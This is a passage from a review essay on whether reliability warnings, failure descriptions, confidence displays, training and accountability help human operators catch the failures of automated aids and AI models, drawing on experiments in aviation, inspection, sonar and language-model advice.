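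None of these experiments changed people's beliefs while keeping the system's answers the same, so the beliefs may partly reflect something else that also affects delegation. Delegating is also different from failing to check. Biswas and colleagues' participants could hand a question to the AI or answer it themselves, but they couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding whether to verify it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Merritt and colleagues tracked how people adjusted their trust in an aid and their estimates of its reliability as that reliability changed, and found no evidence that these adjustments predicted how well people identified the aid's failures. One possible reason is that an operator can know how often a system fails without knowing which of its outputs are wrong.

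## Does telling people that a system is unreliable help them catch its failures?

If operators can't be counted on to learn a system's reliability from experience, their employer can tell them how reliable it is. This takes little effort and could work before the system has ever failed. In the clearest test so far, people were more likely to catch a system's only failure if it came while they expected the system to be unreliable. In other studies, people who were told a reliability figure changed their beliefs but hardly changed their behaviour, or they reported dangers more or less readily without getting better at recognising them.

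### Changing only what people expect

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (published online in 2021 and in print in 2023), Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues had participants act as air traffic controllers in a simulation, with automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation failed only once, by missing a conflict. The researchers told some participants to expect the same reliability throughout and others to expect it to change. The failure came either while participants expected high reliability or while they expected low reliability.

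When people expected the automation to have low reliability, they detected the failure more often and trusted the automation less. Trust grew over the session, though, as long as nothing went wrong.

This design avoids the problem that people using a more reliable system also see fewer failures. Nobody had seen the automation fail before the critical conflict, so neither practice nor the frequency of past failures can explain the difference. The automation also did the same work for everyone. That leaves the instructions as the explanation, presumably because they changed how reliable people thought the automation was.

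The experiment is therefore better evidence that perceived reliability affects detection than any comparison of systems could be. It is less informative about how perceived reliability has this effect. People who expected failures may have looked at the aircraft more often, or they may have looked just as often but needed less evidence to conclude that the automation had missed something, as in the earlier example of a person watching a gauge.

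A single warning would probably also lose some of its effect over months, since trust rose during the experiment even without new information about the automation. A participant who hears that the automation is now less reliable may guess that the experimenters have planned a failure, and he only has to stay alert until the session ends. A controller who hears the same thing at work may then see months of correct outputs.

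### When experience competes with the figure

Two older experiments are often cited as evidence that telling people how reliable a system is improves how they use it. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of military terrain, with help from either another person or a machine. They told half of the participants how many errors the aid had made. According to Schuler, those participants were more favourable to using the aid, whether it was human or automated. That is an improvement if people had been neglecting a good aid, but it doesn't show that they caught more of the aid's errors.

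Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid that helped people decide whether a target was a friend or an enemy. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants what it was. Those participants made more appropriate adjustments to how readily they treated a target as hostile than the others did. Schuler classes the reliability figure they were given as a predictive value, which is the probability that a signal from the aid is correct.

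Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested whether people would act on an incorrect reliability figure. Participants did two warehouse tasks at once, matching bar codes and dispatching trucks, and an aid that was 75% reliable helped them with the trucks. The researchers told them it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

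At first people believed what they were told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed from the true reliability, while those told 60% kept underestimating the aid's reliability until the end of each experiment. Yet the groups hardly differed in how often they acted on the aid's alarms or did nothing when it was silent.

A simple learning rule would not predict this lopsided result. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, an initial estimate of 90% for a 75% reliable aid would fall to about 79% on average after 40 cases, and an initial estimate of 60% would rise to about 71%. Both should be close to 75% by the second day. People may be slower to give up a low opinion of an aid than a high one. Or they may underestimate imperfect aids whatever they are told, which would bring the first group down to the correct estimate and keep the second group below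 it.

The failure to change behaviour is more important for anyone planning to issue a warning. It seems to contradict the result of Bowden and colleagues, but the two situations were very different. An aid that is wrong in a quarter of cases gives people plenty of evidence of its own, and after a few days a figure from the first morning has little to add. Participants in the air traffic experiment had no failures to learn from, so they had only the instructions to go on. If this explains the difference, stated reliability should matter most for systems that rarely fail. Those are also the systems for which a wrong figure would take longest to correct. (The two teams measured different things as well. Barg-Walkow and Rogers recorded how people used the aid, which need not change in step with the share of its failures they caught.)

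Telling people how reliable a system is doesn't always change what they believe about it. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied how people inspect components, such as those in nuclear plants, for defects without damaging them. In her third study, people evaluated inspection data with an automated aid. Telling them that the aid was highly reliable did not change how they perceived its performance, so she concluded that no difference in how they used it was to be expected. They agreed with some of the aid's errors, which she linked partly to checking it less, and they also overruled it when it was right. Their corrections made the measurements of defect size less reliable overall.

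Bertović's statement did not change participants' belief about the system's reliability, so her experiment couldn't test how a change in belief would affect checking. Her result is therefore not evidence that belief has no effect. The same applies to any warning that people do not take in.

### Which figure, and in what form

In the experiment by Du and colleagues that Schuler reanalysed, all 60 students heard how accurate the threat-detection system was, in one of three forms. One group of 20 heard its overall reliability. A second heard its hit rate and the share of harmless cases in which it correctly stayed silent. A third heard its predictive values for alarms and for silences.

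For the less reliable of the two versions, overall reliability was 74%, the figures in the second group were about 87% and 69%, and those in the third were 54% and 92%. Only the third group shows how likely the system is to be right when an alarm sounds or fails to sound, which is what an operator needs to know. To work that out from the second group, an operator would also need to know how common threats were, which the students had to estimate for themselves.

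The table shows what each group did with that version during the second half of its 50 trials.

| What the students heard | Alarms checked | Silences checked | Correct decisions after a silence | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 68% | 49% | 92% | 265 |
| Hit rate and correct silences | 65% | 64% | 95% | 256 |
| Predictive values | 74% | 14% | 94% | 278 |

Students who heard the hit rate checked silences as often as alarms, although nearly half of the alarms were wrong and only one silence in 13 was. Those who heard the predictive values concentrated their checks on the alarms. They had more time for the joystick task and scored highest overall across both versions of the system.

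They probably also found fewer of the threats that the system missed. If they chose silences to check at random and every check worked, they would have found about 14% of the missed threats, compared with 64% for the students who heard the hit rate. This hardly affected their decisions because the system missed only two threats in 50 trials. Under the experiment's scoring, they were right to leave the silences unchecked. If each missed threat had been a bomb, the same accurate information would have led them to neglect the failures that mattered most. Telling people how reliable a system is can improve their overall performance while causing them to detect a smaller share of one kind of failure.

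Every student in that experiment was given some figure, so Schuler ran another with a group that was given none. The 78 students, split into three groups of 26, worked with the same system for 100 trials. The system gave 60 alarms, of which 40 were true, and stayed silent on the other 40 trials, correctly on 30 of them. One group heard the predictive values as percentages, and another heard them as frequencies (counts such as 40 out of 60). Earlier research on single tasks had suggested that people reason better with counts. The table compares the first and last 25 trials.

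| What the students heard | Alarms checked | Silences checked | Correct after an alarm, at the end | Correct after a silence, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% → 43% | 67% → 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Percentages | 66% → 40% | 66% → 42% | 74% | 81% |
| Counts | 65% → 40% | 48% → 41% | 76% | 80% |

People who heard that a third of alarms were false and a quarter of silences missed a threat did not check more than people who heard nothing. If anything, they checked silences less, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also made no more correct decisions and had no higher total scores. By the end, ten of the 26 students who had heard counts consistently accepted silences without checking, compared with four of those who had heard nothing. A format that makes a figure easier to grasp can evidently make people more comfortable with an unreliable system.

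Schuler concluded that the figures helped people settle into a way of using the system slightly sooner. That is plausible, because the students who were not given the figures were still changing their behaviour at the end. But he took those students' data from his earlier experiment, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment. More importantly, all the students found out after every trial whether they were right. This feedback, which many operators at work would lack, gave the uninformed group a substitute for the figures.

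He also chose a system whose value was hard to judge. A person who fully understood that 67% of alarms are true might still not know whether to check the next one without knowing how burdensome checks are and how serious mistakes are.

### More suspicion or better judgement

When a warning leads people to reject more of a system's wrong outputs, it may have made them better at recognising mistakes, or it may have made them reject more outputs of every kind, including correct ones. Suppose an AI model answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and a person decides whether to accept each answer. The table shows the person's decisions without a warning and with each of two imaginary warnings.

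| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80 of 100 |
| Warning that makes him more suspicious | 14 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 69 of 100 |
| Warning that makes him more discerning | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 86 of 100 |

Both warnings raise the failure detection rate from 40% to 70%, but the first leaves the person worse off than before, because he rejects 17 more right answers to avoid six more wrong ones. An experimenter who counted only wrong answers would think the two warnings equally good.

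Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well a person tells one kind of case from another, and response bias measures how readily he gives one answer instead of the other. Here sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Without a warning, *d*′ is about 1.0. It stays at about 1.0 with the first warning, which changes only the response bias, and rises to 1.8 with the second.

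Blanket suspicion does less damage if a person checks the answers he doubts instead of discarding them. Suppose he checks every answer he would otherwise have rejected, and checking always shows whether an answer is right. Without a warning, he makes 16 checks and finds eight errors. With the first warning, he makes 39 checks and finds 14 errors, which is about four extra checks for each additional error. If missing an error is worse than making four extra checks, the warning was worth giving, even though it did not help him tell which answers to doubt. Whether a general warning helps therefore depends heavily on whether people can and do check the answers they doubt.

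Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, measured sensitivity and bias separately. Seventy people looked for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. For part of the session, they had an aid that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The aid had two settings, both of which were right 83% of the time. One raised false alarms in 12 of every 50 images without a mine and missed five of every 50 mines. The other raised six false alarms and missed 11 mines. The researchers told only one of two groups which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect.

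The information made no significant difference to people's sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell images with a mine from images without one. It did affect their response bias, or how readily they reported a mine. Uninformed people reported mines more readily on the setting where the aid raised more false alarms, while informed people reported them about equally readily on both settings. Sensitivity doesn't directly measure how well people spot the aid's errors, but if the information had improved that ability, their final decisions should have improved too, and they did not.

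Informed people also trusted the aid more, although what they had heard was mostly about its mistakes. An organisation that admits to errors may therefore lose less of its users' confidence than it fears. But more trust is not an obvious benefit here, because after practice people were right 84% of the time without the aid and 81% or 82% of the time with it.

The script that Knocton and colleagues read out wrongly gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials". These were percentages of the images without a mine, and false alarms occurred on only 12% or 6% of all trials. Anyone who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were, and got no feedback during the main trials that would have corrected the mistake.

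### Knowing better and acting anyway

Operators may fail to act on a belief about an alert even when the belief is correct. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional airline pilots fly a simulator in which an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. All of the pilots shut the engine down, although the other engine indicators did not confirm the fire. Yet they said afterwards that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown.

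The pilots already knew that an alert can be false and could state the correct rule, so they would have learned nothing new from a briefing on the alert's unreliability. They failed to apply the rule correctly when they had an alarming message in front of them and little time.

These pilots could have checked for a fire by reading a few indicators, which takes seconds. If a pilot has no way to check, he may be right to shut the engine down when he believes there is even a modest chance of a fire, because a fire is far worse than an unnecessary shutdown in an aircraft that can fly on its remaining engine. Pilots may also be readier to believe in a fire in a simulator, where instructors routinely stage emergencies, than on an ordinary flight.

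The pilots may not have thought they were breaking their rule. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots can misremember what they saw, and a pilot who believes he saw other signs of fire will think he had the confirmation he says he requires. If so, reminding him of the rule wouldn't help much. A procedure that made him read the indicators aloud before touching the engine controls would help more, because he would have to look for the confirmation.

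### Warnings about AI models

Many AI products carry a permanent notice that the model can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice hallucinations (plausible but false answers), looking especially for evidence about chatbots and similar tools that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt but had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

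Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students ChatGPT to help with diagnosis and showed only some of them the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not significantly change how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues tested measures that drew attention to the source of AI-generated misinformation. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the measures did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

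Neither result matches the discerning person in the example above. Spearing and colleagues' participants did not even behave like the suspicious person, at least towards the false claims, which still influenced them although their opinion of AI fell. An organisation that evaluated its warning by asking users how much they trusted the chatbot would have concluded that the warning worked.

These experiments do not show whether warnings make people check. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, and point out that nearly all researchers measure reliance while few measure the two earlier steps. A student might read the notice, look up the diagnosis, fail to find the mistake and follow the advice. His result would look the same as that of a student who had ignored the notice. The warning could do no more than prompt him to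 check, and he would have needed a better way of checking to find the mistake.

Still, there is good reason to expect little from a permanent notice. It is like an alarm that sounds for every output, so it can't help anyone decide which outputs to check. Such an alarm has hit and false-alarm rates of 100%, and its positive predictive value is just the share of outputs that are wrong. The usual wording, "can make mistakes", doesn't include even that share. It is equally true of a model that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong once in 10,000 answers.

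A stated accuracy at least distinguishes between those two models. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that the accuracy they claimed for a model affected how much people trusted it, but that this effect could change with the accuracy people then observed. Much the same happened to the estimates in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment. Both results imply that a user who sees plenty of right and wrong answers will rely less on the stated accuracy, while a user who seldom finds out whether an answer was right has little else to go on.

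Researchers have also tried describing reliability in words. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles with the help of a simulated recommender. One group had a recommender that was right 90% of the time and was told that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. The other had one that was right 65% of the time and was told that it was "only reasonably reliable" and might make errors fairly often. The second group had a stronger warning and many more errors to learn from, but the groups did not differ in how often they correctly rejected bad advice.

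That result is hard to read as a test of the wording alone, because the researchers changed the description and the recommender together. A warning might have helped the second group while something else about working with a poor system held them back. But the result doesn't support the hope that people who know a system is mediocre will become good at recognising its mistakes.

Some designers go further and show how confident the system is in each recommendation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that this did not improve the accuracy of people's decisions, the time they took or their trust. It attributes the benefits found in other studies to their participants being busy with a second task, since people with less time to verify advice may rely more on the system's stated confidence.

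## Is it more useful to know when and why a system fails than how often?

An operator who knows how often a system fails can work out roughly how many outputs are worth checking, but to choose which ones, he needs to know when the system tends to fail or how uncertain the current output is. Experiments suggest that knowing either can help people catch failures. However, explaining a system's errors can also make people trust it more than they should, and a confidence score helps little unless it tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

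### Where to spend 100 checks

Suppose that the clerk's software copies figures from 1,000 invoices and gets 50 of them wrong, and that he has time for 100 checks, each of which reveals 80% of errors. The 200 handwritten invoices account for 40 of the mistakes, and the 800 printed ones for the other ten. The software also marks the 100 entries it rates as least certain, which include 30 of the mistakes. On average, he would get these results:

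| What the clerk knows | What he checks | Errors there | Errors he finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of entries are wrong | 100 entries at random | 5 | 4 |
| Most errors are on handwritten invoices | 100 handwritten invoices | 20 | 16 |
| Which entries are least certain | The 100 marked entries | 30 | 24 |

The clerk makes the same number of checks and estimates the software's overall reliability at 95% each time. A researcher who measured only perceived reliability and the amount of checking could not explain why the clerk finds six times as many errors in the last row as in the first.

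Knowing when a system fails also changes how much checking is worthwhile. If each check takes a minute and each missed error wastes an hour, as before, checking saves time when more than about 2.1% of entries are wrong. If the clerk knew only the overall error rate of 5%, he would do best to check everything, which would take 1,600 minutes, including the time lost to the ten errors he missed. If he knew that errors were more common on handwritten invoices, he would check those 200 and leave the printed ones, of which only 1.25% are wrong. His total would fall to 1,280 minutes, although he would catch only 64% of errors instead of 80%.

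He should still spot-check a few printed invoices, in case a supplier changes its layout and the software begins to misread it.

### Conditions and reasons

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told participants how the automation's reliability depended on context and compared the results with those of earlier experiments, in which participants were told nothing about reliability. Participants who knew the context caught significantly more failures when the automation's reliability was constant and high, the condition in which people usually do worst. The researchers attributed the improvement to participants dividing their attention more efficiently, which they thought happened because participants better understood how the automation behaved.

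Schuler writes that Bagheri and Jamieson told people the automation's hit rate and that this did not improve performance. Their own summary, which is the better authority on what they found, contradicts him on both points. He may have been thinking of other conditions of the experiment, since they report an improvement only under constant, high reliability. But his account misdescribes the main result, so it should not count as evidence that information about context is useless.

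Still, the evidence for context is weaker than it first appears. The people who knew the context were in a different experiment from those who did not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hearing when a system is likely to fail also reminds people that it does fail. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to tell one group only the failure rate, and another group the same rate and the conditions in which the system is likely to fail. The study of railway signallers also showed that a better understanding does not always lead to more checking.

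Learning why a system fails can simply make people trust it more. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students do the camouflaged-soldier task with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. An explanation of why it might make mistakes increased their trust in it and their reliance on it. The explanation was that the aid looked for human-like shapes, and that the shading of a tree, for example, can look human.

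Whether the extra trust was warranted depended on how good the aid was. As Schuler notes, Dzindolet and colleagues judged trust by comparing the aid's accuracy with the person's own, so it was a mistake to distrust a more accurate aid or trust a less accurate one. The explanation corrected students' distrust of a good aid, but it also encouraged students with a poor aid to trust it.

Explaining why the aid makes errors doesn't make them rarer, so by itself an explanation gives people no reason to raise their estimate of how often the aid is right. But it may make the errors less alarming. A student who sees the aid report a soldier where there is plainly only a bush may conclude that it is broken, while one who knows it can mistake certain shapes for soldiers may attribute the error to that limitation.

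The students could have used the explanation to decide where to look more carefully. If shadows under trees cause false reports, a report of a soldier among trees deserves more suspicion than a report of one in an open field. Overall measures of trust and reliance can't show whether anyone reasoned this way, because the explanation should lead students to trust the aid less in some pictures and more in others. A researcher would have to compare how often students overruled the aid in each kind of picture.

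### How doubtful is this output?

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

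The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Both groups were professional pilots with information about the aid's reliability, but only one group could tell when its advice was doubtful, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence on the question.

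A confidence display may be especially helpful for icing. If there are only two likely diagnoses, doubt about one is a reason to try the other, and the pilot can soon tell from the aircraft's response whether he chose correctly. The clerk who learns that an entry is doubtful, by contrast, knows only that he should check the invoice.

Other experiments have found smaller benefits or none. In research that Schuler reviews, Sorkin and colleagues (1988) compared an ordinary alarm with one whose four levels indicated how likely a problem was. The four-level alarm helped people only when their other task, tracking a target with a joystick, was difficult. This fits the suggestion that stated confidence matters more to people who have little time to verify advice, though only six students took part. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) tested a similar alarm in a radar simulation where people searched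 for enemy submarines. It did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects, but it affected how readily they reported one and where on the screen they directed their attention.

Redirecting operators' attention should help most when they can't examine every output closely. An operator with one task and plenty of time may examine them all closely whether or not the system marks some as doubtful.

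### Showing the working

Designers can also show operators how a system reached its advice, so that they can look for mistakes in it. Researchers call this *transparency*. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Everyone saw how an automated recommender had scored the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. About half also saw which hazards, such as thunderstorms, the recommender had included in each score and how much they had changed it. If it left out a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart of scores, so these people could find the mistake by comparing the two.

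The fuller display helped people confirm good advice and reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. With the basic display, people handled good advice significantly worse when it came from a 65% reliable recommender than from a 90% reliable one, but with the fuller display the difference was not significant. The paper concludes that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice just because it came from a mediocre system.

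The scoring doesn't quite support that conclusion. People succeeded only if they chose the recommended vehicle and correctly judged whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. Someone who accepted the recommendation but misjudged the information counted as a failure. The fuller display made that judgement easier, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with how willing people were to take advice.

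The fuller display did not help people reject bad advice. Those who had it rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable system but only 65% from the more reliable one. With the basic display, people rejected 67% of the more reliable system's wrong recommendations. The paper suggests that people examined the system's working less closely when it was usually right, but the study did not record where they looked. It also included few failures, as at most 12 of the more reliable system's 120 recommendations were wrong. The effect of reliability was not significantly larger with the fuller display than with the basic one.

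If the suggestion is right, transparency, like any other raw information, helps only if the operator uses it to check the system. It makes each check quicker, so by the earlier rule more checks are worthwhile. A display of the system's confidence has an advantage because a low figure can draw the attention of an operator who did not intend to check.

More information can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied people working with a software agent that suggested convoy routes. People became less complacent when they could see the agent's reasons, but more complacent again when they also received information that was hard to interpret. An operator who can't tell what a detail implies may find it easier to accept the recommendation than to work out whether the detail counts against it.

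### When the confidence signal is wrong

A system's confidence figures are well calibrated if about 70% of the outputs with a figure of 70% are right, about 90% of those with a figure of 90%, and so on. Badly calibrated figures can still be useful. If the software overstated its confidence in every entry by ten points, the order of the entries would not change, so the clerk who checked the 100 least certain entries would find the same 24 errors, although he would underestimate how many were left.

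Confidence figures that are no lower for wrong outputs than for right ones are worse than useless if people believe them. Suppose the software marked 100 entries at random. They would contain five errors on average, like any other 100. A clerk without the marks who checked 300 random entries would find about 12 errors. If he believed the marks and checked only those 100 entries, he would find about four.

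Failures are most dangerous when the system's confidence stays high. A confidence figure calculated from the system's own data can fail as the Royal Majesty's position alarm did, for instance when a sensor sends wrong but plausible readings. The figure can help an operator decide where to make an independent check, but it can't replace that check.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to an AI's misleading confidence figures. People relied too much on the AI when the figures were too high and too little when they were too low, and they had trouble noticing that the figures were wrong. Helping them recognise the problem reduced their over-reliance, but it also made them distrust the AI and reject good advice. This is not surprising, because someone who knows that the confidence figures are unreliable still doesn't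 know which outputs are wrong.

### Training with failures

People can also learn how a system fails by watching it fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some saw the aid fail during training. Verifying a diagnosis required opening certain information, and the researchers measured complacency by how much of it each person opened.

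People who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses significantly more than the others did. But the training did not eliminate complacency, and commission errors remained a risk. When the aid later gave wrong advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, though some who checked too little did not make the error.

The kind of failure people see in training also matters. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours to run a simulated plant with automation that repaired faults. The automation always worked for one group. For a second group, it detected the faults but misdiagnosed some, and for a third, it failed to detect some. A week later, everyone worked with automation that failed in both ways.

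People who had trained with undetected faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had seen the automation miss faults, but the trainers had not shown them any wrong diagnoses. It was therefore reasonable for them to conclude, wrongly, that they should watch for missed faults but could rely on the diagnoses.

This is a serious limitation, because trainers can stage only the failures they have thought of. On the Royal Majesty, the officers' experience with more obvious GPS failures had not prepared them for a silent one.

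The training also affected trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. The benefits of training may last longer, though. In the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure kept checking after their trust had recovered. An employer who wants to know whether the effects of training have lasted would learn more from a record of what operators check than from asking how much they trust the system.

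### Learning where an AI model fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examined how easily people can work out where an AI model goes wrong. Participants decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about simple objects and learned from the results. The researchers controlled the rule that determined when the AI was wrong. People did better with the AI when the rule involved few features of the object, and when the AI was always wrong in the cases the rule covered instead of only sometimes. An employer choosing between two equally accurate systems therefore has reason to prefer the one with the simpler pattern of errors.

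In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still make the people who work with it perform worse. This can happen if the new version makes errors in cases the old version handled correctly, because users have learned not to check those cases.

Learning when a large language model will fail is harder because people use these models for so many tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of a model on one question after seeing it answer another, and compared these expectations with what various models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. A good answer to a hard question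 led people to expect good answers to questions that seemed easier, but the model got some of those wrong.

Developers can test a model and tell users what they find, so that users don't have to discover the pattern themselves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of case. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. A general warning could at best help people recognise failures.

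Telling people about a pattern may not be enough for them to use it. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find groups of cases in which people should rely on an AI more or less than they did, and to describe each group in words. They then taught people the resulting rules with examples and feedback. The training improved accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in poor-quality images, but it did not help them with a question-answering task. Without the training, advice about when to rely on the AI did not help either.

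Descriptions of when and why a system fails depend on someone having found the pattern and on the pattern staying the same. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, stress that people have to adjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates. A description of last year's model could prevent this by directing their checks to cases the new model may handle well.

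### When a language model expresses doubt

A language model can express doubt about a particular answer as it gives it, and the wording affects how much people rely on the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with its answers less often and answered more questions correctly. Further analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

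This is a better result than researchers have found for permanent notices, but Kim and colleagues wrote the expressions of doubt themselves. A real product can bring the same benefit only if its model expresses doubt mostly when it is wrong, because doubt expressed in every answer would be no more informative than a permanent notice.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how well users can judge real models' answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more likely to be correct. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers could. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect those probabilities, people's confidence came closer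 to the models' accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The models in that study are several generations old, so the gap may be larger or smaller today. Rewording also helps only with errors to which the model assigned a low probability. If a wrong answer has a high probability, wording that reflects it more faithfully would make people more confident in the mistake.

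## What else makes people check?

Operators may know when a system tends to fail and still not check it. Employers can try to change this without teaching them more about the system. They can hold operators accountable for mistakes, pair them with a colleague, have them do the work by hand now and then, or insert deliberate errors into what they check. They can also redesign the task so that checking is easier or comes first. Experiments support some of these measures, but few researchers have recorded how much correct advice people rejected as a result.

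### Holding people accountable

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports that, in the experiment comparing students with and without a flight computer, students who felt the computer had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both omission and commission. They reported this feeling after the session, so some may have been excusing mistakes they knew they had made.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000 with 181 people who were not pilots. Participants checked the computer more and made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy on the automated tasks. Accountability for other aspects of the work did not help. So an employer who judges staff by how many cases they get through shouldn't expect that to make them check.

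Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, accountability gives the operator more reason to check, because he bears some of a loss that would otherwise fall on someone else. It can also make him check too much. If his manager blames him for missed errors but never for delays, the safest policy for him is to check everything and reject whatever he can't confirm.

Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional airline pilots, who may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and pilots may describe themselves as accountable because they check a lot.

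*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of accountability and knowledge of the system on people selecting job applicants with the help of an AI. Some participants read that the system could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. Only reading about errors led people to check more, and people who checked more chose better applicants. Being told that one is responsible is a much weaker form of accountability than having to justify one's decisions to somebody, so this result doesn't contradict the one from 2000.

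### A second person

If one person misses 31% of a system's silent failures, two people watching independently should both miss about 10%. Skitka's team tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. The computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

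On average, crews missed 1.85 (31%) of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. Both members of a pair relied on the same computer, and each may have left the checking to the other. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A second person is also expensive. He might be more useful if he saw only the raw information and not the computer's messages, but the crew experiment did not test that.

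The researchers also varied what they told the crews about checking:

| What the crews heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the computer's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, because people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two particular kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference. It reduced the share of wrong instructions that crews followed from 64% to 43%, or by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The order to check had a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no significant effect. In the space-capsule experiment, seeing an early failure reduced the share of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, but the tasks are too different to tell which measure works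 better.

The explanation did not reduce omission errors. An instruction on the screen gives people a chance to remember what they have learned, but there is no such prompt when the computer misses an event. The researchers analysed only these two kinds of error, so their results don't show whether the explanation also made crews ignore more correct instructions.

### Practice at dividing attention

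People mostly miss failures when they have other work to do, so some researchers have tried to train them to divide their attention better. In *variable-priority training*, trainees practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most. They learn how much worse they do at each task when they neglect it, and they get used to switching. Metzger and colleagues used this method in 2000 to train people to monitor automation, and reported that it reduced complacency. The training takes time, and any extra attention to the automation may still be taken from another task. However, it gives people no particular reason to reject correct advice.

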